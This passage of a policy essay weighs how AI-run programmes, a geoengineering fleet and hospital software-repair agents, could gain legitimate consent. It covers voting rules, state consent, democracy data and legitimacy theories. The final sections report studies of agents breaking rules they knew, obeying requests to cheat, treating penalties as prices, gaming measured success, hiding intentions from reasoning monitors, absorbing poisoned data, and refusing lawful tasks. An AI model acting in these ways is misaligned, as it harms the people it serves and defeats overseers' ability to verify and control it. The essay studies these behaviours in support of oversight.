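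The model also represents cooling as a single number, although states would care about each region's rainfall as well as the global temperature. If they voted on several such choices at once, every plan might lose to some alternative.

Letting states with a quarter of the votes reduce the cooling seems wise early on, when nobody knows how harmful the particles will be. After decades of operation, too little cooling might become the more harmful mistake, so the fleet should move to any lower target slowly.

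Weitzman admits he has no good answer to why a government would agree to be bound by such votes. He sees one advantage over negotiations to cut emissions, since states do not first have to settle who pays for what. However, if the organizers had to compensate countries for failed harvests, much of the dispute over money would return.

### Two thirds of the states and 9% of the people

Weitzman would give each country votes in proportion to its population, whereas the General Assembly gives each member one vote. If every member votes, the 129 least populous, from Somalia down to Tuvalu, are just enough for a two-thirds majority. Their populations add up to 727 million, based on the figures in Worldometer's *Population by country*. That is 8.8% of the world's population, which is about 8.30 billion in 2026 according to INED's *All countries*. Both sources draw on UN population estimates.

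The five permanent members of the Security Council have 2.04 billion people, or 24.6% of humanity. China accounts for more than two thirds of that, while Britain and France each have less than 1% of humanity. India, the most populous country with 17.8%, has no permanent seat.

Weighting votes by population would also concentrate power, but in different states. The seven most populous states have 51% of the world's people, so they could defeat the other 186 in a simple majority vote. India and China alone have 35%. Under Weitzman's rule, those two could reduce the cooling whenever they agreed to, and nobody could increase it if both objected.

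### One proposal under four rules

Suppose all 193 UN members have joined a cooling treaty and are voting on whether the AI controller may raise the cooling from half a degree to one degree. India, China, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria, Brazil, Bangladesh and Ethiopia vote against it, and everyone else votes in favour. If votes are weighted by investment, and the members paid for the fleet in the proportions MacAskill proposes for his AGI project, the United States holds 52% of the votes and the other eight founders together hold 15%.

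| Voting rule | Support | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per state, two thirds needed | 185 of 193 states (96%) | Passes |
| Votes by population, more than half needed | About 49% | Fails |
| Votes by investment, two thirds needed | At least 67% | Passes |
| Double majority of states and people | 96% of states, about 49% of people | Fails |

The eight opponents have just over half of the world's people, but under the first rule they have only eight votes. The proposal also passes if votes are weighted by investment, because the nine founders have enough votes to pass it by themselves, however many shares the opponents have bought.

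The outcome also depends on how a double majority is defined. The EU's Council of ministers normally requires 55% of the member states, representing 65% of the EU's population. The Montreal Protocol's double majority counts developing countries separately from the others, with one vote per state in each group. Under the Protocol's rule, the proposal would pass, because the eight opponents are all developing countries and more than a hundred other developing countries would outvote them.

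Requiring a double majority, of both states and people, makes decisions harder to pass, which suits an increase in cooling. Applying the same rule to reductions would make a harmful programme harder to scale back. States would therefore need a lower threshold for reducing the cooling, as in Weitzman's proposal.

### India's share of a joint AGI project

MacAskill's plan takes some account of population when it divides the 10% of shares reserved for countries in good standing. It divides half of them equally and half by population. If all 193 UN members took part, India would get about 0.03% of the project from the first half and 0.89% from the second, or about 0.92% in total. If the nine founders did not share in the reserve, India would get about 1.01%.

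These amounts matter because Forethought describes a board of governors with a representative from every country that has more than 1% of the investment. The reserve would put India, which has more than a sixth of the world's people, just below or just above that threshold, depending on whether the founders take a share. The reserve might not help India at all, since the threshold refers to investment and India would have paid nothing for its reserved shares.

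India could also join and buy more. It would need only a little over 1% to secure a seat, even if its reserved shares did not count. But even if it bought the entire 23% available to later members, it would have less than half as many votes as the United States. The eight smaller founders would average almost 1.9% each. One of them, New Zealand, has 5.3 million people, and India has about 280 times as many.

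### The case for each kind of weight

Equal votes give small states some influence. Tuvalu has about 9,400 people, so weighting votes by population would give it roughly 0.0001% of the total, even though a rising sea threatens its whole territory. States also take on a treaty's duties as equals, and Tuvalu and India would both have to not interfere with the cooling aircraft. But equal votes make one Tuvaluan count for as much as 158,000 Indians. A rich government might also cheaply win the support of dozens of small states by offering them aid.

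Forethought argues for weighting votes by power mainly because the United States might otherwise build AGI alone and leave other countries with no vote. Decisions may also be faster in a project that one country can usually direct. The unilateralist's curse is another reason, because a vote cannot prevent a country from launching its own fleet unless that country respects the result. A powerful country is more likely to respect a vote in which it has real influence.

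Bostrom and colleagues consider giving the vote to exactly those able to act, partly because they are often easy to identify. They note that this could skew the result by excluding countries that lack a fleet because they looked into cooling, judged it a bad idea and stopped working on it. They add that it may be unfair to give a vote to a country that intends to go ahead whatever the outcome, since only the others would be giving up their freedom to act.

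Giving a strong country's vote more weight may therefore be necessary to keep it in the agreement, but its strength does not entitle it to decide about another country's rainfall. Weighting votes by investment is easier to defend for software repair, because the investors could choose the tools and set the budget while each state could still refuse to let the agents into its systems.

Population weights treat people as equals wherever they live. They also fit Weitzman's reasoning best, because his rule minimizes the total loss to individual citizens only if each country's votes are proportional to the number of people affected. If a treaty also required a majority of states, neither the seven largest countries nor the 129 smallest, which hold 9% of humanity, could decide for everyone else. But Weitzman's model assumes that all the citizens of a country want the same thing. In a real vote,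 India's government could cast 1.48 billion votes for more cooling even if almost half of its citizens opposed it.

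## Does a government's consent count as the consent of its people?

When a government ratifies a treaty, it binds its country legally, even if its people had no say. It can also give their moral permission, depending on whether they could choose and remove the government, whether anyone at home could examine the treaty, and whether the government was free to refuse it. Philosophers disagree about how much of this is necessary. By one count, 74% of people live in autocracies, so a treaty that all 193 UN members had ratified could still lack the agreement of most of the people it affected. For the repair agents, a hospital's own consent can partly make up for the flaws in its government's consent, but the organizers of the cooling have no second source of permission.

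### From the voter to the operator

Suppose a voter in a democracy wants safer hospitals and supports a party that promises to join the software-repair treaty. Several other people will make choices on her behalf before an AI agent changes anything in her local hospital.

A citizen's vote for a party doesn't show what she thinks about a particular treaty, because the same vote also covers taxes, schools and everything else in the party's programme. A party's share of seats may also differ from its share of the vote. At the British general election of July 2024, Labour won 34% of the vote on a turnout of about 60%, so roughly one registered voter in five chose the party that took 63% of the seats.

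Parliament leaves foreign policy largely to the executive, which gains the power to speak for the country abroad. Members of parliament lose much of their ability to judge what the executive does, because they usually don't see the drafts that ministers see.

The executive then instructs its negotiators, who reach agreement by trading concessions. The health ministry may want to ban the agents from reading patient records, and the negotiators may drop the ban in return for lower fees. They make these trades in private, partly for a good reason. Buchanan and Keohane cite the political scientist David Stasavage's argument that representatives who bargain in public are tempted to take aggressive positions, which makes the talks more likely to collapse.

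Governments may still disagree about the text their negotiators bring home. The legal theorist Philip Allott called a treaty "disagreement reduced to writing", and negotiators may agree on a phrase such as "necessary repairs" because each government reads it differently. Parliament can usually accept or reject the text but cannot rewrite it, so members who dislike one clause about patient records must decide whether to give up all the repairs to avoid it.

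The treaty then gives an operator a task and some discretion. Even in a democratic state, officials make many decisions that no voter has considered. Buchanan and Keohane warn that popular influence can become "so attenuated as to be merely nominal", and that international institutions lengthen the chain of delegation. AI agents would add another link, since they might decide thousands of times a day whether a repair is worth the risk of restarting a machine.

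Some of these steps improve on what the voter could do alone. The negotiators probably know more than she does about security flaws, and she can help vote the government out at the next election. But she can only judge its record as a whole, and the treaty may run for another ten years after the government leaves office.

### When parliament votes on a treaty

The legal scholars Pierre-Hugues Verdier and Mila Versteeg compared the law of about a hundred countries over two centuries and found that parliamentary approval of important treaties had become much more common. The rules still differ a good deal from country to country.

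| Country | Who must approve a major treaty before ratification |
|---|---|
| Switzerland | Parliament, and also the voters if 50,000 citizens demand a referendum on a treaty with important legal rules |
| Germany | Parliament, by passing a law |
| Netherlands | Parliament, though 30 days of silence counts as approval |
| United States | Two thirds of the senators present, if the president submits it as a treaty |
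| United Kingdom | No vote is necessary, but the House of Commons can delay ratification by 21 sitting days at a time |
| India | The government alone, unless the treaty requires new laws |
| China | The standing committee of the national legislature |

The British government could therefore ratify a software-repair treaty without a vote in parliament. In China the committee does vote, but the Communist Party allows no rival to compete for power. A parliamentary vote adds little to a government's consent if members cannot safely vote no.

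American presidents make most international agreements without a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Between 1939 and 1989, the United States made 702 treaties and 11,698 executive agreements, according to a study that the Congressional Research Service prepared for the Senate. Only about 6% of the total went through the Senate as treaties. Congress had authorized many of the executive agreements by ordinary law, sometimes years earlier and in general terms, while presidents made others on their own authority.

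President Barack Obama joined the Paris climate agreement in 2016 without asking the Senate. The United States left under Donald Trump in 2020, rejoined under Joe Biden in 2021 and left again in January 2026. Each change followed a presidential election, so voters had some influence. But if the United States joined the software-repair treaty this way, its hospitals could lose the agents whenever the presidency changed hands. A Senate vote might not prevent that, since presidents also claim the power to leave treaties the Senate has approved.

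The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026*, an annual assessment of political regimes by a Swedish research centre, finds that the United States' score for legislative constraints on the president fell by a third in 2025, to its lowest level in over a hundred years. The electoral side of American democracy remained stable, so voters could still replace the president, but Congress did less to restrain him between elections.

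### How many governments can speak for their people

V-Dem counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies, according to WEXFO's *V-Dem 2026 freedom of expression under historic pressure* (2026). Because several autocracies are very populous, 74% of the world's people live in autocracies, compared with 50% in 2005. About 600 million people, or 7% of humanity, live in liberal democracies, where courts, legislatures and civil rights restrain the elected government. In 2025, 41% lived in countries becoming more autocratic, a group that overlaps with the 74%.

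According to Democracy Without Borders, V-Dem classes India, China, Indonesia and Pakistan, four of the five most populous countries, as autocracies. Voters have far more control over some of these governments than over others. Indian voters ended the governing party's parliamentary majority in 2024, which could not happen to the Communist Party in China. V-Dem's classification of India reflects pressure on the press, civil society and the opposition. The Economist Intelligence Unit's index classes India as a flawed democracy.

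India has 17.8% of the world's people, so classifying it as a democracy instead of an autocracy would cut the share living in autocracies from 74% to about 56%. Our World in Data reports that the number of people with democratic rights fell from 3.9 billion in 2016 to 2.2 billion in 2025, and India's 1.4 billion people account for most of that fall.

### If state consent is enough

Buchanan and Keohane call the position that legally valid state consent is enough the "International Legal Pedigree View". A stricter version would require states to reaffirm their consent from time to time. The view has the great advantage that anyone can apply it by reading the list of ratifications. But it would also count a military junta's consent as much as an elected government's, even if the junta ratified the software-repair treaty only a year after seizing power. Buchanan and Keohane reject the view because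 an illegitimate government has no legitimacy to pass on.

A defender can reply that treating all governments alike protects weak countries from strong ones. If outsiders may disregard a government because it is undemocratic, a powerful state has an incentive to call its opponents undemocratic. Buchanan and Keohane answer that this protection does not justify giving tyrannies a veto over valuable institutions. They add that weak states are the majority in most multilateral bodies, and are generally in more danger when powerful states act outside those bodies.

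The answer works better for a body that writes trade rules than for AI agents that enter hospitals. If the organizers ignored the junta's refusal, the governments and companies that run the agents would decide instead, and the patients could not vote for them either.

### Representative governments and fair bargains

Christiano starts from state consent because states remain the main institutions that make power accountable to ordinary people. But he requires governments to be highly representative of their people and to negotiate as equals. Experts may help make the rules if they pursue aims the states have set. He also limits states' freedom to refuse to cooperate on urgent moral aims.

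His account of fair negotiation requires more than the absence of force and fraud. When two individuals bargain, he wants them to have equal access to the knowledge relevant to their interests and an equal opportunity to refuse or leave the deal. He admits that he has not fully worked out how this applies to states.

Suppose the government of a poor democracy has only three specialists in medical software. The countries that supply its hospitals offer the repair agents and say they will stop supporting older machines in any country that declines. Parliament approves the treaty by a large majority. On the pedigree view, nothing is wrong with this, and international law would normally uphold the treaty, since economic pressure of this kind does not void it. Christiano would have reason to call the bargain unfair, because the country could neither judge the risks well nor realistically refuse.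 Buchanan and Keohane similarly argue that a weak democracy hardly joins the World Trade Organization voluntarily, given how much it would lose by staying out.

The suppliers could correct much of this by paying for technical advisers whom the poor country chooses, continuing to support the older machines either way, and letting the country leave later without losing the repairs already made.

Christiano also rejects a simple vote of all the people concerned. If everyone in China and Vietnam voted together on a treaty between the two countries, each person would count equally, but Chinese voters could decide how Vietnam was run. He thinks such votes would disrupt the legal and political systems that people depend on for justice. If Vietnam has to consent as a whole, its institutions can work out how a new duty fits with existing law. This matters for software repair because countries have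 very different rules about patient records.

Philip Pettit is a philosopher in the republican tradition, which defines freedom as not living under someone else's unchecked power. In *International Representation by State-independent Bodies*, he argues that a people can have only one final spokesperson on any set of issues, because two might make conflicting promises. He holds that for most purposes this spokesperson has to be the state.

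Pettit sets a lower standard than Christiano for when a state may speak for its people. In his sense, people authorize a state if they see enough merit in its laws to obey them for reasons besides fear. Such a state need not be a democracy, although citizens of a good democracy have a larger share of control. On this view, a one-party government that ruled by law could accept the repair agents on its people's behalf, but a regime that ruled by terror alone could not. The test is hard to apply from outside, because people who obey out of conviction may behave the same way as people who obey out of fear.

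Pettit also thinks that groups independent of the state can help to represent a people. He compares the state to a rider who lets a herd choose its path and intervenes only when an animal strays. For example, hospital engineers from many countries could draft and publish the rules for repair agents. A government that disliked the draft would have to explain its objections and hear the engineers' reply before blocking the rules or opting out. The engineers would probably look for solutions that all sides could accept, whereas government negotiators tend to trade concessions. The arrangement would work less well in countries where engineers could lose their jobs for contradicting the ministry.

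### An equal voice when people disagree

In *State Consent and Disagreement in International Law-Making* (2016), the international lawyer Samantha Besson gives consent a narrower role. She argues that international law's legitimate authority comes mainly from its ability to coordinate states that need to act together but reasonably disagree about how, not from consent. In her view, consent still matters because a democratic state that withholds it from a rule is exempt from that rule's authority and has no moral duty to obey it.

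Democracies settle disagreements at home by majority vote, but Besson argues that states do not form a single democratic community as citizens do. No world parliament gives every person an equal vote. Until one does, respecting each democracy's refusal to consent is the best available way to give its people an equal voice and to help small countries resist domination by large ones.

Only democratic states can claim the exemption, and they cannot use it to escape absolute prohibitions such as the ban on torture. Their consent must also be free, fair and informed. A parliament that approved the repair agents without knowing how often they damage machines would not have given informed consent, so the operator would have to publish that rate before the vote.

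Suppose a democracy declines the agents because its parliament would rather use its own engineers, and a neighbouring dictatorship declines them because it dislikes foreign inspection. For Besson, the democracy's refusal frees it from any moral duty to accept the treaty, but the dictator's refusal does not free the dictatorship. That alone does not give the agents a right to enter, because the organizers would still have to show that the treaty had authority over the country for some other reason. Coordination would be a weak reason if the participating states could protect their own networks without repairing the dictatorship's.

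Besson later revised her position in *From Equal State Consent to Equal Public Participation in International Organizations*, a chapter written with the legal philosopher José Luis Martí. They ground the legitimacy of international institutions directly in democracy instead of coordination. They want states to remain the main representatives of their peoples, but they find several faults in equal state consent. One is the number of undemocratic states, and another is that even elected governments may escape control at home when they act abroad. Powerful states also impose their views on weaker ones, and some groups of states may lose every vote. Finally, the world's most vulnerable people are a majority of humanity but live mostly in a few very populous countries, so few governments represent them.

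Besson and Martí would replace most vetoes in international organizations with an equal right to participate. They would also let cities, regions and private organizations represent a state's people alongside the state, which would keep priority. Many cities have elected governments even in undemocratic countries. Besson and Martí acknowledge that these extra representatives have faults too. Cities leave out rural people, and campaign groups usually aren't controlled by the people they claim to speak for.

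Their proposal suits software repair because cities and regions run many hospitals. A treaty could require both the national government and the city council to agree before the agents entered a municipal hospital's systems. In the cooling case, a city council could take part in the debate, but it could not exempt its city from the change in weather.

### Judging the programme instead of the signature

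Buchanan and Keohane's own standard concentrates on how an institution behaves. They presume that it needs the continuing consent of democratic states that respect rights, but they do not consider this consent enough. They add three tests:

- Minimal moral acceptability: the institution does not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, such as physical security.
- Comparative benefit: no feasible alternative would do significantly more good without excessive costs of changing over.
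- Integrity: its conduct roughly matches its own procedures and goals.

An institution's claim to legitimacy is stronger the more of these tests it meets and the more fully it meets them. In unusual circumstances, an institution that fails one might still deserve support, for example if it protects basic rights and the alternatives are worse.

Outsiders can rarely check all this. Buchanan and Keohane therefore require an institution to explain its controversial policies, publish information that people can use, and let outsiders challenge its goals and the standards used to judge it. They compare a secretive institution to a used-car dealer who won't let a mechanic look at the car, so the buyer may reasonably assume that something is wrong.

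The UN's Oil-for-Food Programme, which let Iraq sell oil under sanctions in the 1990s to pay for food, illustrates the integrity test. Iraq sold $64.2 billion of oil to 248 companies and bought humanitarian goods from 3,614 companies. More than half of the companies paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks. An inquiry also charged that the UN's own supervisors had not followed required procedures. The Security Council had properly authorized the programme, so anyone applying the pedigree view would have found no problem.

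Under the comparative-benefit test, the software-repair programme would have a weak claim if ordinary updates from the manufacturers could do as well, even with 193 ratifications. Under the integrity test, keeping the agents in hospitals after their two-year limit would also weaken its claim. Openness to revision would let patient groups argue that the programme should measure hours of lost ventilator use as well as the number of flaws repaired.

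This standard is demanding, but Buchanan and Keohane designed it for institutions that mostly make rules and seldom use force. They deliberately give these institutions a weaker kind of authority than philosophers usually give states. An agent that changes a hospital's machines exercises power more directly than a trade body does. Meeting the standard can show that a repair programme deserves support, but it doesn't seem enough to show that the agents may enter a hospital whose director objects.

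### Legitimacy through results

Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, argues that an international institution can have some legitimacy because of its results, even if it is undemocratic and did not arise from a fair agreement. He uses the philosopher Joseph Raz's account of authority, which has two conditions. First, following the institution must help people act on the reasons that already apply to them better than relying on their own judgement would. Second, acting well on the matter must be more important than deciding for oneself.

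Lefkowitz thinks governments often judge unfairly in international affairs. Officials know little about people abroad and have strong incentives to favour their own citizens, so an international body may not have to be very good to do better. He treats Buchanan and Keohane's standard as a way to recognize, from outside, a body that does better.

Christiano accepts that meeting the standard may give people reason to go along with an institution's decisions, but he denies that it gives them a reason that holds even when they think a decision is wrong. Lefkowitz replies that Christiano is rejecting something good because it is imperfect. He argues that people's own judgements are biased too, so they may treat others more justly by deferring.

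Suppose the agents propose 1,000 software repairs and 970 are sound. The hospital's engineers object to 40, and they are right about 25 of them. If the hospital always defers to the agents, it makes 30 mistakes. If it heeds every objection, it refuses 15 good repairs and accepts 5 bad ones, for a total of 20 mistakes. The agents' high overall success rate is therefore not enough reason for the hospital to defer to them when its engineers disagree. To judge whether it should, the hospital would need the operator to publish how the disputed repairs turned out.

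Raz's second condition also matters, because a patient may want to decide who reads her records even if a machine would choose more wisely. A theory based only on results could also encourage a coalition to act first and seek approval once it had good results to show.

Lefkowitz also argues that people must accept common rules only when they cannot otherwise treat one another justly. Two countries can usually do so without sharing repair agents, as long as neither lets its infected computers harm the other, so neither would have to join the treaty. He considers climate policy one of the very few matters in which everyone has a significant and roughly equal stake. That shared stake strengthens both the case for common rules on cooling and everyone's claim to help make them.

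### What people say they want

Surveys offer some evidence of what people think, independent of what their governments say. The University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed about 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025, and roughly three quarters thought AI needed international laws. In 2024, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation presented about 3,600 registered American voters with arguments for and against several AI policies. More than three quarters, including majorities of both Republicans and Democrats, favoured working towards an international agency to regulate large AI projects. The US government has nevertheless told the Security Council that it opposes global governance of AI.

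People also seem more open to global authority than their governments are. Farsan Ghassim and Markus Pauli surveyed about 42,000 people in seventeen countries and found majority support in almost every country for a democratic world government that dealt with global problems. The United States was the main exception.

In some poorer regions, the public and their governments may disagree about solar geoengineering. Chad Baum and colleagues surveyed just over 30,000 people in thirty countries and found more support for climate intervention technologies, including solar geoengineering, in the global South than in the North. But African governments have asked for a commitment not to use solar geoengineering. Either the survey or the governments could be the better guide to what people there want. Most respondents had probably heard little about the technology beforehand, and online samples in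 poorer countries tend to miss rural people, who depend most on the rain.

These answers are a poor substitute for consent. Someone who wants international rules for AI has not agreed to let an AI system change her hospital's software, and no large survey appears to have included a question about such a mandate. Respondents also give up nothing by answering a general question. The organizers of a repair programme could learn more by describing a specific mandate to a randomly chosen group of citizens, letting them question engineers for several days and then asking them for a decision.

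### People whom no government represents well

A government may welcome a treaty because the treaty would harm a minority. If repair agents could read patient records, a government that persecuted an ethnic group might consent in the hope of using the records to find the group's members. Negotiations may never reveal the problem because, as Lefkowitz notes, negotiators might present only the views of the domestic majority. The mandate would have to forbid the agents to give records to the police, even if the government asked for them.

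Indigenous peoples have a stronger claim to give or refuse consent separately from their government. The General Assembly adopted the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples in 2007 by 143 votes to 4. The declaration asks states to consult indigenous peoples through their own representative institutions, in order to obtain their free, prior and informed consent, before adopting measures that may affect them. It is not binding, and governments and indigenous groups disagree about whether it gives indigenous peoples a veto.

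This principle has already affected research on cooling. In 2021 a Harvard University team planned to test a balloon over northern Sweden for a later solar geoengineering experiment. The test flight would not have released any particles. The Saami Council, which represents the Saami, an indigenous people of the region, objected to the technology and complained that nobody had consulted them. The project's advisory committee recommended suspending the flight, and Harvard ended the project in 2024. Sweden is one of the world's most democratic countries, but the Saami did not think its institutions had spoken for them.

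The UN's refugee agency counts about 4.4 million stateless people, who are citizens of no country, and believes the true number is higher. They include most of the Rohingya, to whom Myanmar denies citizenship. About a million Rohingya live in camps in Bangladesh. The Bangladeshi government would decide whether repair agents could enter the clinics that treat them, but the Rohingya cannot vote in its elections. The treaty could let patients of any nationality complain directly to its supervisor.

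Future generations cannot consent, and a cooling programme could commit them to decades of flights. Since 2016, Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner, who reviews and makes recommendations on public bodies' decisions but cannot block them. The parties to a cooling treaty could appoint a similar office and give it the power to delay an increase in cooling. They could also reaffirm the treaty every ten years, so that people born after the launch would eventually have some influence. But by then stopping quickly might be dangerous, so the new voters would have a narrower choice than the people who approved the launch.

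### The cost of leaving out autocracies

If only democracies could authorize an AI programme, the consent would better represent the people of the consenting countries, but those countries have 26% of the world's people. China would have no vote, and neither would India if the parties relied on V-Dem's list of democracies. Buchanan and Keohane add that democracies tend to be richer, so an institution that answers only to them may neglect the world's poorest people.

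Such a rule would deny software repairs to hospitals because their patients live under rulers they did not choose. For cooling, it would let a quarter of humanity change the weather for everyone else. It would also give China, which could presumably build its own fleet, little reason to respect the decision.

The parties to a repair treaty could instead respect a dictator's refusal without treating his agreement as sufficient. Overriding his refusal would transfer power to foreigners whom the patients control even less. If he agreed, the agents would still need the hospital's consent, and the supervisor would have to be able to hear complaints without going through the government. Patients would still suffer if the dictator refused, and a hospital director who feared him might not be free to say no to the agents.

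This solution does not work for cooling, because no hospital or city can accept cooling on its own. The parties could count every government's vote and also require a majority of the democracies to approve any increase. This would resemble the separate majorities in the Montreal Protocol. But somebody would have to decide which states were democracies, and a government that expected to be left off the list would have good reason to stay out of the treaty.

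## Could a treaty hold an AI system to its mandate?

Even if every government and hospital accepted the software-repair treaty, they would be consenting only to what its mandate allows, so the agents would have to stay within it. A treaty could probably hold an AI agent to clear limits, such as a list of networks it may enter, if the parties also enforced those limits from outside the agent. The treaty's text alone is not enough, because in several tests in 2026, agents broke rules that applied to them. Vague limits, such as a ban on unnecessary repairs, are harder to enforce.

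### How treaty-following AI would work

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes agents that carry out their operator's instructions unless doing so would breach a treaty that the participating states have designated. The proposal responds to the danger that a government could order an agent to break a treaty, or that the agent could do so unasked because the breach would help its government. Other states could not tell which had happened. Human officials sometimes refuse illegal orders or leak them to the press. AI systems seem less likely to do either, because in experiments they complied with requests to cheat much more often than people did.

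Suppose a health ministry tells a repair agent to secure a hospital's network by Friday. The agent would check the instruction roughly as follows:

1. It looks for anything in the instruction, or in its own plan, that might breach the treaty. The fastest plan involves copying the patient database to test a repair on it.
2. It finds the clause that may apply, a ban on reading patient records, and considers plausible readings. Copying an encrypted file may or may not count as reading it.
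3. If the text does not settle the question, the agent consults other rules of international law, or the rulings of a tribunal that the treaty names.
4. It estimates the chance that the plan would be a breach and compares this with the legal risk the treaty accepts.
5. If the risk is too high, it refuses and looks for another plan, such as testing the repair on invented records.

If the treaty accepted a 5% risk and the agent estimated the risk at 30%, the agent would refuse to copy the database. A full analysis before every action would be slow and expensive, so agents could reserve it for doubtful cases or reuse the stored reasoning of other agents.

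*Mind The Gap* (2026) objects that this procedure assumes a model can reflect on legal questions and decide to refuse. The objection has some force, because the reasoning a model writes down may not be what produces its actions. *Treaty-Following AI* acknowledges this and adds that developers who penalize bad intentions in the written reasoning may only teach the model to hide them. It suggests that states could instead test the agents on many cases until the states found the agents' decisions acceptable. People already assess human judges largely by their decisions, since they can't observe a judge's thoughts directly.

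### How other states could check

Each party would want to know that the others' agents run the approved model. Inspectors could compare the weights of the model in a data centre with those of the approved model. They could also measure the data centre's energy use to detect heavy computation that does not appear in the agent's written reasoning. The treaty could require every agent to connect regularly to a certified server, which would compare a random sample of its legal judgments with those of an independent agent.

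This would spare governments from showing one another every order they give their agents, which might reveal secrets. But inspectors would still have to look for hidden data centres running agents without the constraint, and repeat their checks whenever a developer released a new version. In the software case, hospitals could help by giving access only to agents with a current certificate from the server.

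### Refusing a breach and pursuing a goal

An agent with a mandate to repair the world's software must pursue the treaty's purpose as well as stay within its limits. An agent that repairs nothing breaches none of those limits, but it leaves the hospitals no safer. The procedure above determines whether a proposed action is allowed, but not which of ten thousand lawful repairs to do first or how hard to try. The harm-avoidance floor has the same limitation, since an agent can always respect it by stopping.

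To train or reward an agent for pursuing a goal, somebody has to measure success. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) describes how agents working in groups can learn to neglect what nobody measures, including security and compliance with rules, when they are rewarded for visible success. If the operator counted the number of flaws fixed, the agents might fix thousands of trivial ones and skip the difficult one in the intensive care unit.

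A more cautious agent may also refuse more lawful repairs. Suppose an agent considers 1,000 lawful repairs and 20 unlawful ones. If it refuses 95% of the unlawful repairs and 10% of the lawful ones, it prevents 19 breaches and leaves 100 flaws unrepaired. That may be justified if a breach could stop a ventilator, but not if most breaches involve only a missing signature.

The parties could have one agent propose and make repairs, and let a different agent, rewarded only for catching breaches, block repairs. A supervisor would publish the priorities. The checking agent would need to see the whole operation. *Treaty-Following AI* warns that when several agents share a task, each may judge its own step lawful even though the combined result is not. For example, one agent might copy a file of patient records, another decrypt it and a third summarize it, without any of them deciding to read the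 records.

### What counts as a necessary repair

Under Articles 31 and 32 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an interpreter must read a treaty's terms in good faith, giving them their ordinary meaning in context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. The context includes the preamble and annexes. The interpreter must also take account of the parties' later agreements and practice, and of other relevant international law. The interpreter may use records of the negotiations to confirm the resulting meaning, or to determine the meaning if it is still obscure or leads to an absurd result.

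Suppose the mandate lets agents make "necessary repairs" to listed hospital systems. An agent finds that the computer controlling a ward's drug pumps has an outdated operating system. Nobody has attacked the computer yet, and replacing the operating system would take the pumps offline for twenty minutes. The table shows what the agent might find at each step.

| Rule | Invented evidence | Does it support replacement? |
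|---|---|---|
| Ordinary meaning, Article 31(1) | "Necessary" can mean indispensable or simply needed to do a job well | Unclear |
| Object and purpose, Article 31(1) | The preamble aims to protect patients from attacks and from interrupted care | Unclear |
| Context, Article 31(2) | An annex allows "upgrades" only when a hospital requests them | No |
| Later practice, Article 31(3) | Agents have replaced such systems in several states without complaint | Somewhat |
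| Special meaning, Article 31(4) | The parties did not define the term | No help |
| Negotiating records, Article 32 | Delegates deleted the words "or desirable" after "necessary" | No |

The narrower reading seems better, mainly because the annex deals with upgrades directly. Practice in several states is weaker evidence than practice showing that all the parties agree. The agent should therefore tell the hospital about the danger and wait for a request. The parties could have avoided most of this work by defining a necessary repair, for example as one that closes a flaw above a set level on a common severity scale.

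An agent's interpretation would guide its own behaviour but would not bind any state. Governments might also want their agents, like their lawyers, to choose whichever defensible reading suits the government's interests. The state supplying the agents might read "necessary" broadly, while a host state read it narrowly. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that the treaty name a tribunal, as the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea does. The tribunal could rule on hypothetical cases before any agent met them, and the agents would follow its rulings. Those rulings might drift from what the parties intended, but the parties could correct them by a later agreement. Until the tribunal ruled, an agent should use the reading that interferes less with the hospital.

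States could also try to influence the agents by planting false evidence. *Treaty-Following AI* describes the Pravda network, which published up to 10,000 pro-Russian articles a day, probably to influence AI models. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated false narratives at least a third of the time. A rival could fill the internet with invented reports of how states apply the repair treaty. The agents should therefore accept evidence of practice only from an archive that the parties have authenticated.

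### How reliably models interpret legal texts

*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 and fourteen models with published weights on 138 insurance disputes, such as whether a damaged navigation device counted as a car "accessory". Each question was phrased in nine ways, for example asking for "no or yes" instead of "yes or no". Such small changes could lead to very different conclusions, and someone with an interest in the answer could exploit this sensitivity. The models' answers also matched those of 1,338 human participants moderately at best.

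Other results are more encouraging. At the 2025 Jessup competition, in which law students argue an invented international case, AI-written submissions received average to superior scores, although judges found their legal analysis weaker than their organization. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) describes giving GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but a sympathetic portrayal of the defendant did not. This pattern would be useful in an agent that has to follow a tribunal's rulings, though it might be a fault in a judge.

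An AI system's interpretation of a treaty can be persuasive without being correct. ASIL's *Large Language Models and the Treaty Interpretation Game* describes ChatGPT's answers on whether tiny animals aboard a crashed spacecraft had harmfully contaminated the Moon. The answers were more persuasive when ChatGPT was told to treat the Vienna Convention's principles as cards in a game. Researchers have also found that models can describe the correct method for identifying customary law without using it to reach their answers.

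*Generative Misinterpretation* (Sobel, Grimmelman and Stein, 2026) concludes that language models are not yet fit for use by judges. Its results for GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are far behind current models, are weak evidence of how often a new agent would make mistakes. But *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) raises a problem that greater skill may not solve. Asking a model what a contested word means assumes that the word has one correct meaning. If negotiators left "necessary" vague because they disagreed, an agent that picks one meaning makes their choice for them. A practical safeguard would be to put each doubtful question to the agent in several wordings and send the case to a person if the answers differed.

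### Whether agents keep to limits

An AI agent can understand a rule and still break it. *ScrapeBench* (2026) tested whether agents respected websites' rules against automated data collection. With neutral instructions, most agents collected data from sites that prohibited it, and they refused only when the instructions included the sites' rules. Agents often checked the rules themselves but did not consistently comply after doing so. Some also refused lawful tasks.

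Putting the rule in the instructions doesn't always work either. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested twelve models as purchasing assistants for companies. Financial incentives, managers' demands and pressure from employees each led to many breaches, even with the rule in the standing instructions. Stating a penalty could lead to more breaches, because a model might treat the penalty as a price worth paying. Treaty-following AI could have this problem if the treaty text given to the agent includes a clause on compensation. The parties could put that clause in a separate agreement.

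*Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) likewise found that agents tended to put completing their task ahead of legal constraints. These experiments covered data collection, purchasing and copyright, so they cannot show how often a repair agent would misbehave in a hospital.

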